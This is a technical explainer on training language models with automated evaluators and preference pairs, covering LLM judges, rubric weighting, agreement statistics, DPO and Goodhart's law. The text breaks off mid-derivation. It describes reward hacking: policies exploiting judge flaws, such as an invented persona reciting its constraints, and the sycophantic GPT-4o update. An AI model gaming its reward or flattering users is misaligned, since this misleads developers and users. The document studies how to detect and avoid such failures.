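# Automated evaluators as preference signals, and the risk of overfitting the measure

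## Fine-tuning on preferences, automated evaluators and Goodhart's law

Preference fine-tuning changes how a language model writes after its main training. It compares several responses to the same prompt, then trains the model to make responses like the better ones more probable. Paid human labellers used to compare the responses, but now an automated evaluator often does. The evaluator is a program, a classifier or another language model that scores each response against written requirements. Developers use preference fine-tuning to make models follow instructions, keep to a length, refuse dangerous requests, or stay in character as a person with a fixed history and way of talking.

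The method is cheap and often works, but training reinforces whatever the evaluator rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. If the developer then tests the finished model with the same evaluator, those mistakes appear as progress in the results. Economists encountered a very similar problem in the 1970s, now known as Goodhart's law.

### Policies, samples and comparisons

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, often more than 50,000 of them. The computer draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Sampling a response means running this procedure to the end, and because of the random draws the same prompt can yield a different response each time. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the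 probability of the whole response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token number $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by trial and reward, a function like $\pi$ is called a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) defines the situation as the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action as the choice of the next token. So the policy is the language model under training, regarded as a distribution over the responses it might give.

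Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example responses, which somebody has to write. Because the model imitates these examples token by token, it learns properties of the whole response, such as whether a character contradicts what she said two paragraphs earlier, only to the extent that the examples display them. Reinforcement learning instead uses a reward, which in the simplest case is a single number for a finished response. Training makes high-reward responses more probable. The reward can come from anything that outputs a number.

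For most writing, nobody can state the reward as a formula. But many people who could not write an ideal response can still say which of two responses is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a training method on this ability in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using simulated robots and Atari games rather than text. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked which clip they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for that by hand.

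To get from choices to numbers, Christiano and colleagues fitted a second network, now usually called a reward model, so that its scores predicted the choices. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the total scores of two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

which depends only on the difference between the scores, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who wins. They also assumed that a rater answers at random one time in ten, because people slip even when the right answer is plain. A comparison does have a limit that no amount of careful rating removes: it puts two responses in order without telling anyone whether either is good. A pair of bad responses still has a winner.

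### From human labels to AI feedback

Researchers applied this approach to language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Constitutional AI* that RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, and they wanted to avoid collecting new ones each time the objective changed. In their group's earlier work at Anthropic, crowdworkers had also rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, which made an assistant evasive, sometimes for the rest of a conversation.

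Their alternative replaced human labels for harmlessness with about ten written principles. First, a model used the principles to criticise and rewrite its own harmful responses, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model then produced two responses to each harmful prompt, and a language model answered a multiple-choice question about which better fitted a given principle. The researchers combined these answers with human labels for helpfulness to train a preference model (another name for a reward model), and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. People still wrote the principles and labelled helpfulness. Crowdworkers who compared the resulting assistants judged the new one less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than assistants trained on human labels alone.

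Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, isolated the effect of replacing human preference labels with AI ones, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They trained one policy on AI labels and another on human labels, then had people compare the results with a supervised baseline. For summaries, people preferred the AI-feedback policy to the baseline 71% of the time and preferred the human-feedback policy to the baseline 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When people compared the two policies directly, they preferred each about equally often. AI feedback did better on harmless dialogue, where 88% of responses were rated harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for the baseline. Both trained policies wrote longer responses than the baseline, which may have influenced the raters, but they still outperformed the baseline after a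 correction for length.

Since quality was roughly equal, cost decided the choice between AI and human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated about $0.06 per AI label against $0.67 for a human one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a wider gap, with a human comparison at roughly $1 to more than $10 and an AI one at under a cent. A statistical review with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), formally describes the substitution as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response to another with the probability that an AI does. How well this works depends on how closely the second probability tracks the first, and on what happens downstream where they differ.

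### The loop

Suppose a developer wants to use an automated evaluator to train a model to play a ship's cook in 1840 who cannot read. The written description of such a character is called a persona.

1. **Write the constraints.** The developer states what every response must satisfy: the cook is illiterate, he knows of nothing after 1840, and he answers in under 120 words.
2. **Sample.** The policy generates several responses to each of many prompts.
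3. **Score.** The evaluator checks each response against the constraints. A short program can count the words. Deciding whether a remark about the newspaper implies that the cook read it takes a language model prompted or trained for the purpose, known as an LLM judge.
4. **Pair or reward.** The developer turns the scores into preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response to one prompt, or uses them directly as rewards.
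5. **Update.** A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to favour what scored well. The developer can stop here or go back to step 2 with the updated policy.
6. **Measure.** An evaluator scores responses from the finished model, and the developer reports the result.

The score from step 3 is a proxy for what the developer wanted, which was a cook that readers would find believable. Suppose the judge has a small flaw and tends to pass any response in which the cook says he never learned to read. Some sampled responses will include this by chance. Because they score well, training makes them more common, and after a few rounds the cook mentions his illiteracy in every conversation, even when it is irrelevant.

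Steps 3 and 6 can use the same evaluator, and developers often have reason to do this because it already exists, costs little to run and encodes their own constraints. But in the cook's case, the same judge's scores would show a large gain in consistency. Catching the fault requires a reference evaluator, which is a stronger or independent evaluator, or a group of people, used only for checking. Lee and colleagues trained their policy on AI labels but used human raters to judge whether it had improved, which is a large part of why their result is credible.

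### Offline pairs and online reinforcement learning

Step 5 can be done offline or online. Offline training uses a fixed collection of preference pairs, usually with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one and needs no separate reward model. In online reinforcement learning, the current policy writes new responses at every step, the evaluator scores them, and the algorithm reinforces the better ones. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a second network to predict the expected reward. It reinforces tokens that led to more reward than predicted, and limits how far any one update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second network and instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt, comparing each one's reward with the group's average.

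Researchers track how far training has moved the policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the policy hasn't changed and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the starting model would rarely have produced. The simplest way to optimise a score is to sample $n$ responses and keep the best-scoring one, which gives a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). That is about 0.2 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) for the better of two responses and about 6 for the best of a thousand. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning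 needed a much larger divergence than best-of-$n$ selection did, both to improve and to over-optimise. Many training runs subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the divergence. Srivastava and Aggarwal explain that this keeps the policy near a model that writes sensibly, when it might otherwise drift into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward.

Much of the experimental evidence about flawed evaluators comes from online training, and its numbers don't transfer directly to offline training on a fixed set of pairs. In online training, the evaluator scores each new batch of responses. If a sampled response gets an undeserved high score, training reinforces it, and the next batch comes from the updated model. The evaluator's errors enter offline training only once, as wrong labels, so overfitting to them should be less severe, though it can still happen. *Revisiting scaling laws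 for reward optimization* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Rafailov and colleagues in which quality also rose and then fell under direct policy optimisation. Repeating steps 2 to 5 with fresh samples each time is somewhere between online and offline training.

### Goodhart's law and three kinds of overfitting

Charles Goodhart, who served as Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, argued in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a pattern in economic data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, if a central bank bases its policy on some measure of money, financial institutions can invent assets that the measure does not cover. The version people usually quote was written in 1997 by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, after a similar sentence by Keith Hoskin: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In an interview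 quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart called the law "a throwaway line in a speech".

School exams are a familiar example of Goodhart's law. Marks are a reasonable proxy for what pupils understand until teachers start teaching to the test, after which marks rise faster than understanding. Teachers adapt on purpose, but fine-tuning can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Sampling produces varied responses, the evaluator overrates some of them, and the update makes those more frequent.

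People call several different failures overfitting, and a check that exposes one can miss another. In the ordinary sense, a model overfits when it memorises its training examples, so that its performance on the same measure rises on those examples and drops on new ones. Developers can detect this by testing the model on prompts they held out from training.

Held-out prompts do not reveal over-optimisation, because the policy's proxy score rises on seen and unseen prompts alike while the quality that the score stood for stops improving and then declines. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, calls this a problem of measurement, not of generalisation. Gao and colleagues demonstrated it by using a large fixed reward model in place of human raters and training policies against smaller models that imitated it. The scores from the smaller models kept climbing after those from the large model had peaked and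 begun to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* follows a strict use of "over-optimisation", which covers only the stretch of training where more proxy reward means less true reward. Before that point the proxy may already overstate the gain, but the gain is real. The distinction from ordinary overfitting is not quite sharp, since Gao and colleagues regard overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

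A clear example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025, which endorsed nearly anything users told it. According to Lambert, its training used a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which overpowered the main rewards. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and users preferred it in trial comparisons. Expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing regardless of the truth. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after release.

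Developers can overfit a benchmark, a standard test used to compare models, without training on it, through their choices about which version to keep and which to submit. When Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model in 2025, it reported second place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes between anonymous responses. The entry was an experimental variant that wrote long, enthusiastic, emoji-filled answers, and the model Meta released ranked far lower. AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge to compare answers, rewarded length so strongly that a correction for it was added. A policy trained against a judge that also favours long answers would rise on such a leaderboard without any benchmark-specific tuning, which makes over-optimisation hard to distinguish from benchmark overfitting.

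## How an evaluator turns stated constraints into a score

To check the ship's cook against his constraints, a developer can combine several kinds of evaluator, and each kind makes its own mistakes.

### Programs and small classifiers

A program takes the text of a response and returns pass or fail. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same text. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, used a word counter to hold news summaries to a tenth of the article's length. When they only asked for that length, between 7% and 60% of first drafts came within 10% of it, depending on the model. They then sent each draft that missed back to the model with its word count and had the model redraft it. All but 4 of the 800 summaries ended up within the limits.

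A program checks exactly the rule somebody wrote, which is often narrower than what that person wanted. A hundred words of nonsense would pass the cook's length limit. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) criticize two benchmarks, IFEval and IFBench, for mostly checking wording and format and leaving the task itself unscored. Their own benchmark gives 10% of the score for following an outline and 90% for everything else, including whether each section covers what it must, which an LLM judge checks. That judge is less exact than a word counter, with an F1 score of 0.73 against human annotations (F1 falls with both missed and false detections).

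A natural language inference classifier is a small model that reads a premise and a hypothesis and outputs the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. To test the cook, a developer can use his reply as the premise and "the speaker cannot read" as the hypothesis. The APC score, which measures how well a response fits a persona, uses these kinds of probabilities. The typical error is a missed implication. "I read it in the paper" is easy to recognize as a contradiction, but a classifier may well return "neither" for "I checked the tide tables", because the contradiction depends on knowing what tide tables are.

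Small classifiers can beat much larger models on a task they were trained for. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports results for chemistry exam answers marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. A fine-tuned classifier agreed with the human marks 86.8% of the time, compared with 70.9% for GPT-4 without examples and 80.7% for the newer Gemini 3 Flash with five marked answers as examples. But the classifier had learned from marked answers to the same exam, and a developer with a new persona has no such data.

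In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), the same researchers tested two general-purpose "decision models", which also return probabilities over fixed answers and write no text. LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, but each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. Where one decision model was most confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Adding a second evaluator of a different design may therefore catch fewer errors than hoped.

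### Judges that grade and judges that compare

To use an LLM judge, a developer writes a prompt containing the constraints, the user's message and the response, and asks for a grade, say from 1 to 5. This is absolute, or pointwise, scoring. The grade is a token like any other, so the judge assigns a probability to each possible grade. Most developers take the grade the judge writes, usually the likeliest one. They can instead take the expected score,

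$$\bar{s} = \sum_k k \, p(k)$$

where $p(k)$ is the probability of grade $k$. Suppose a judge gives one response a 50% chance of a 4, 40% of a 5 and 10% of a 3, and gives another 50% for a 4, 10% for a 5 and 40% for a 3. The likeliest grade is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.3 and 3.7. For a yes-or-no question, the equivalent is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this number as its baseline because the bare verdict discards most of the information about ranking.

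In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the expected score was more accurate than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 cases, partly because the most likely grades can tie. In one test with the small model Llama-3.1-8B as judge, they tied on 35% of pairs.

Whether the judge should reason in writing before it answers is less settled. In Wang and colleagues' tests, reasoning often hurt because it led the judge to commit to one grade, which narrowed the distribution. With expected scores, dropping the reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 73% to 79%. But their judges date from 2024, and newer models reason better. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured "spurious correctness", the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose stated reasons don't match a reference explanation. On one benchmark, this share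 fell from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, but rose from 24.9% to 29.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

When LLM judges grade incorrectly, they usually grade too high. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four small open models grade search results from 0 to 3. The models graded higher than human assessors on 45% to 67% of passages and lower on 5% to 12%. They were also about as confident when wrong as when right, so a judge's probabilities can help rank responses without indicating which grades are wrong.

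A comparing judge reads two responses and picks the better one, which gives preference training the form of data it needs. It can register differences too small to change a grade. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was better at comparing than grading (90.5% against 88.0% on a standard benchmark), while Llama-3.1-8B was slightly better at grading. Comparison requires more calls as the number of samples grows. Eight responses make 28 pairs, or 56 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Both orders are needed because a comparing judge's typical error is to favour a response because of its position.

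### Weighted rubrics

A rubric splits the judgement into criteria. An LLM judge, or a program where one will do, decides each criterion separately. Let $s_i$ be 1 if criterion $i$ holds for the response and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_i$ be its weight, which is negative for something the response should avoid. The usual score is

$$R = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

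The denominator is the most a response could earn, and clipping raises any negative result to 0. If a rubric contains only penalties, the *Autorubric* software starts at 1 and subtracts the share of the total penalty weight that the response incurred.

Suppose a user asks the cook about Queen Victoria's wedding, which took place in February 1840. He replies that the Queen has married Prince Albert and that the first mate read him the news. But he talks like a lawyer, and he says he wishes he could telephone his sister about it.

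| Criterion | Weight | Holds? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing implies that the cook can read | +4 | 1 | +4 |
| He answers the question | +3 | 1 | +3 |
| He talks like a working sailor | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| He mentions something later than 1840 | −2 | 1 | −2 |

$$R = \frac{4 + 3 + 0 - 2}{4 + 3 + 3} = 0.5$$

A reply in which the cook reads the wedding report himself, but answers in convincing sailor's talk with no anachronisms, scores (0 + 3 + 3)/10 = 0.6. It ranks higher even though it breaks the constraint with the largest weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, and measures it by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific medical item without analysing it raised the rubric score by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When criteria were grouped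 so that none earned credit unless all were met, naming an item no longer raised the score.

Weights can also misrepresent how much each criterion affects the total when the judge returns probabilities instead of 0 or 1. Suppose it gives 0.9 to responses that meet one criterion and 0.1 to those that miss it, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another. With equal weights, the first criterion moves the total four times as much as the second. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that this happens even when the judge correctly separates good responses from bad ones on both criteria.

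### Writing and splitting the criteria

Most guidance recommends atomic criteria. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) defines an atomic criterion as one with exactly one requirement that can fail on its own. "The cook is illiterate and has never left the Atlantic" is compound, so a judge that finds only half of it satisfied has no correct answer. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) adds that a criterion should contain the facts needed to check it, such as "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" instead of "mentions the capital of Canada".

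*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) distinguishes two ways to turn criteria into a score: explicit aggregation, where a formula adds up separate verdicts, and implicit aggregation, where the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single number. Separate verdicts show which criterion failed. They should also limit the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others, but the evidence on how strongly LLM judges show this effect is poor. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found more halo in LLM judges than in some human raters on one set of essays and less on another, and warns that the statistic depends heavily on how researchers calibrate it. A known risk of reading the whole rubric at once is that its order can affect the result. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering the rubric changed which response ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts.

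The score also depends on which text the judge splits up. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked judges whether a reference text fully supported an answer, counting omissions as faults. On one dataset, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of incomplete answers when it split the answer into claims and checked each one, because every claim was true and the procedure didn't check for omissions. When it split the reference and looked for each piece in the answer, it recognised 87%, using about 11% more tokens. Zhang had made the incomplete answers by leaving out half of the reference answers, so this second procedure was almost bound to do well. For a persona, completeness is usually the wrong goal, since the cook shouldn't recount his whole life in every reply. Splitting his reply into claims and checking them for contradictions works better than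 giving credit for each persona fact he mentions.

### How developers validate an evaluator

To validate an evaluator, a developer compares its verdicts with human labels. Percent agreement is the share that match, but some matches happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their usual mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, the observed disagreement over the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for missing ratings and can count a near miss on an ordered scale as less serious than a large one.

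Correcting for chance can lower agreement substantially. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the majority vote of three LLM judges agreed with human experts on 69.2% of comparisons, but kappa was 0.30. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that about 85% agreement on the benchmark MT-Bench corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since their agreement figure excludes pairs that people called ties. They also found that a judge's rank depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on a benchmark of objectively checkable answers.

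Neither statistic separates false positives (failing responses that the evaluator passes) from false negatives (good responses that it fails). Take 200 responses, of which 100 meet a criterion and 100 don't:

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses passed | 98 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| Failing responses passed | 28 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 |
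| False-positive rate | 28% | 2% |
| Reported pass rate (true rate 50%) | 63% | 37% |

In training, evaluator A would reward more than a quarter of the failing responses. Evaluator B would reject many good ones. That mostly slows learning, but if the responses it wrongly fails share some quality, training can also remove that quality. Real evaluators err in both directions. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that LLM judges of programming feedback accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. The judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* were stricter than the experts. When an expert found that a plan violated a rubric item, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they also failed items that experts accepted.

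These two error rates also distort reported results. If $\theta$ is the true pass rate, the expected reported rate is

$$\hat{p} = \theta(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - \theta)\,\text{FPR}$$

where FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through an evaluator with a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 10%, which overstates any true pass rate below 75% and understates any above it. Given a set of human-labelled responses, a developer can estimate both rates and solve for $\theta$.

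Agreement among evaluators is no substitute for human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure that rewrites the parts of a rubric on which LLM judges disagree. The procedure increased the judges' agreement with each other but not their agreement with people.

### Position and length bias

Position bias is the easiest fault to measure, because nobody needs to know the right answer. If swapping two responses changes the verdict, one of the verdicts is wrong. Zarei and colleagues found that four judges, forced to choose between summaries of similar length, picked the same position in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs. The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt, so moving the article could reverse the bias.

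Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of wins for the response shown first. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125) also gave almost identical verdicts when asked again, so repeating a judgement doesn't reveal the bias. A model with low bias on one test may still show high bias on another task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.041 on this test, but *BayesJudge* (2026) records 908 summary evaluations in which Haiku's verdict changed with the order. In 794 of them, Haiku chose the second position both times.

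The basic remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and discard pairs whose verdicts conflict. Zarei and colleagues also let judges answer "equal" and had them reflect on each criterion before deciding. Together these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

Measurements of length bias conflict. In Zarei and colleagues' first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, which fell to 57% once they equalised the lengths. Longer summaries may also contain more information, so bias may not explain all of the 74%. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. The correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, compared with about 0.25 for the uncontrolled summaries. Perhaps the summaries were close in quality, so length had more influence on the verdicts. If so, the summaries are the better guide to preference training,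 where the two responses often come from the same policy. Yu and colleagues tested length more directly by shortening passages while keeping their meaning, and their judges' relevance grades fell. Judges can also favour text from their own model family, which is a particular danger when the policy belongs to that family.

### When a policy trains against the evaluator

All of these statistics are averages over a particular set of responses. The false-positive rate, for instance, is

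$$\text{FPR}(\pi) = P_{y \sim \pi}\left(\text{evaluator passes } y \mid y \text{ fails the criterion}\right)$$

and it depends on the policy $\pi$ that wrote the responses. Recall the flawed judge that passes replies in which the cook says he never learned to read. If that remark occurs in 1% of failing replies in the test set, the flaw adds at most one percentage point to the measured rate. If training spreads it to half of the failing replies, the flaw can add fifty. The judge hasn't changed, and its score on the test set is the same as before. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, describe a similar problem in search engine research, where people validate evaluators on yesterday's systems and then use them to rank new ones.

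*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its fixed test set strongly predicted how well a reward model picked the best of several samples, a use that leaves the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the outcome also depended on whether the policy and the reward model shared a model lineage. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy with two judges that scored 87.9 and 88.5 on that benchmark. Reward rose in both runs, but one policy kept improving and the other collapsed. The judge used in the collapsed run had the higher benchmark score, but also the higher rate of spurious correctness (36.7% against 20.1%). The other judge belonged to the same model family as the policy, which may have contributed to the difference.

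In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of several sizes to imitate a larger reference judge of short stories. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering matched the reference judge's choices more often than those that answered directly. But when used for online training, the direct judges produced policies with higher peak ratings from the reference judge in seven of eight matched settings. This doesn't establish that reasoning caused the difference, because the two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, the reference judge itself answers directly, and a limited check with another judge was inconclusive. However, among versions of a single reasoning judge saved at different points in its training, a less accurate version could also train a better policy than a more accurate one.

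## How scores become preference pairs and change the model

In an invented example, a user asks the ship's cook how he keeps the salt beef fit to eat, and the developer samples four replies from the policy. A program checks the 120-word limit. For each of the other two constraints, an LLM judge outputs the probability that the reply meets it. A reply's score is the sum of these three results, so the maximum is 3.

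| Reply | Cannot read | Nothing after 1840 | Under 120 words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice: "Soak it overnight, change the water twice and boil it slow." | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Recital: "I never learned my letters, sir. It's 1840 and I'm cook aboard this ship." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Cookery book: "My book says to soak it for a day." | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Freezer: a 150-word speech about his electric freezer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |

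The recital gets full marks without answering the question because none of the three constraints requires an answer. The judge is also more confident that the cook is illiterate when the cook says so than when he talks about soaking beef. The usual rule marks the highest-scoring reply as chosen and the lowest as rejected. Here the recital is chosen and the freezer speech is rejected, so the advice, which is the only good reply, isn't used in training.

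### How developers choose the pairs

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current method for building preference pairs, used for a family of Japanese and English models. For each prompt, the developers sampled four responses at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature sets how random the sampling is. At 1.0 the computer uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower values favour the most likely tokens. The open model gpt-oss-120b graded most responses for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The developers paired the best response with the worst, and kept the pair only if the best scored above 6 and the two were at least 2 points apart. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This left about 155,000 pairs for the smaller of their two models. Other developers build pairs from checking programs or from persona measures such as the APC score.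 In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, for example, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) use one checking program per constraint.

If the temperature is too low, the four replies will be nearly the same, and the judge's random errors will decide which one wins. A higher temperature or more samples will give a wider spread of quality, but more samples don't always make better pairs. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, raised the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 for four models and paired the best with the worst each time. Results on AlpacaEval 2 mostly fluctuated or fell. With 200 samples, rejecting a reply about two standard deviations below the prompt's average score worked better than rejecting the worst one, perhaps because the worst of 200 is usually so broken that the policy learns little from avoiding it. Under a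 simpler rule, the rejected reply was the worst of five random samples and the chosen reply was the best of the full set. More samples then helped in nearly every case.

The quality of the chosen reply seems to matter most. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to sort the replies to each prompt into five quality levels. When they always rejected the worst reply, raising the chosen one from the second-lowest level to the best lifted the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they always chose the best reply, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever level they rejected. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Khaki and colleagues in which rejecting a randomly drawn reply worked about as well as rejecting the worst one. If this holds for personas, a reply that wrongly gets a top score does more harm than one that wrongly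 gets a low score.

However, the rejected reply can't be too close to the chosen one in score. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs whose chosen replies scored two standard deviations above average. The model's win rate was 48.2% when the rejected replies scored two standard deviations below average, but 34.6% when they scored one above. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that in the wider literature, some researchers maximise the difference in quality while others prefer pairs that barely differ.

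A minimum gap also reduces label noise. Suppose the judge's grades contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. The judge will then put two replies in the wrong order 36% of the time if their true gap is half a point, but only 8% of the time if it is two points. The filter does not remove consistent errors. If a judge consistently overrates recitals, it will score them far above other replies, and pairs containing them will still pass.

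Whole-number grades often tie. If all the replies to a prompt get the same grade, there is no preference to learn and the developer can drop the prompt. When only some replies tied, the LLM-jp-4 developers randomly drew one chosen reply from those with the top grade and up to two rejected replies from those with the bottom grade. Random draws avoid favouring whichever sample came first. But if a good answer and a recital share the top grade, they are equally likely to become the chosen reply.

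Length needs separate treatment because judges may favour longer replies. If the chosen reply is longer in most pairs, the policy learns to write longer replies. A cap on the length ratio only reduces this effect, since the chosen reply could still be up to 50% longer in every pair. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports that simply filtering out long responses lowered win rates, while selecting pairs with a tunable length control gave better results.

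Most of these recipes sample from the policy itself, so the pairs contrast things the policy does, including its mistakes. Other models can write better replies for the chosen side, but if they write only that side, the policy may also learn their mannerisms. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFTLENS*, guarded against this kind of problem when they trained models to ignore irrelevant facts about the user. They collected ten candidates per question from other models, then had Claude Sonnet 4.7 rewrite both the chosen and the rejected reply in the same format. From an existing dataset, they added only pairs in which the two replies differed in length by at most 20 tokens.

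Mixing on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the policy itself, with data from other sources can help. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of their data on-policy, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good chosen responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones.

Answers sampled from the policy may still depend on the judge. LLM-jp-4's judge, gpt-oss-120b, had also written most of the answers used for supervised fine-tuning. The policy's samples therefore imitated the judge's writing, and any bias the judge had towards that style would have carried over into the preference pairs.

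### From pairs to a loss

DPO starts from the same objective as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before training. (It has nothing to do with a reference evaluator.) For a reward $r(x, y)$, the aim is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

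where $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to reach this goal from preference pairs without fitting a reward model first.

The objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Nobody can calculate it directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response.

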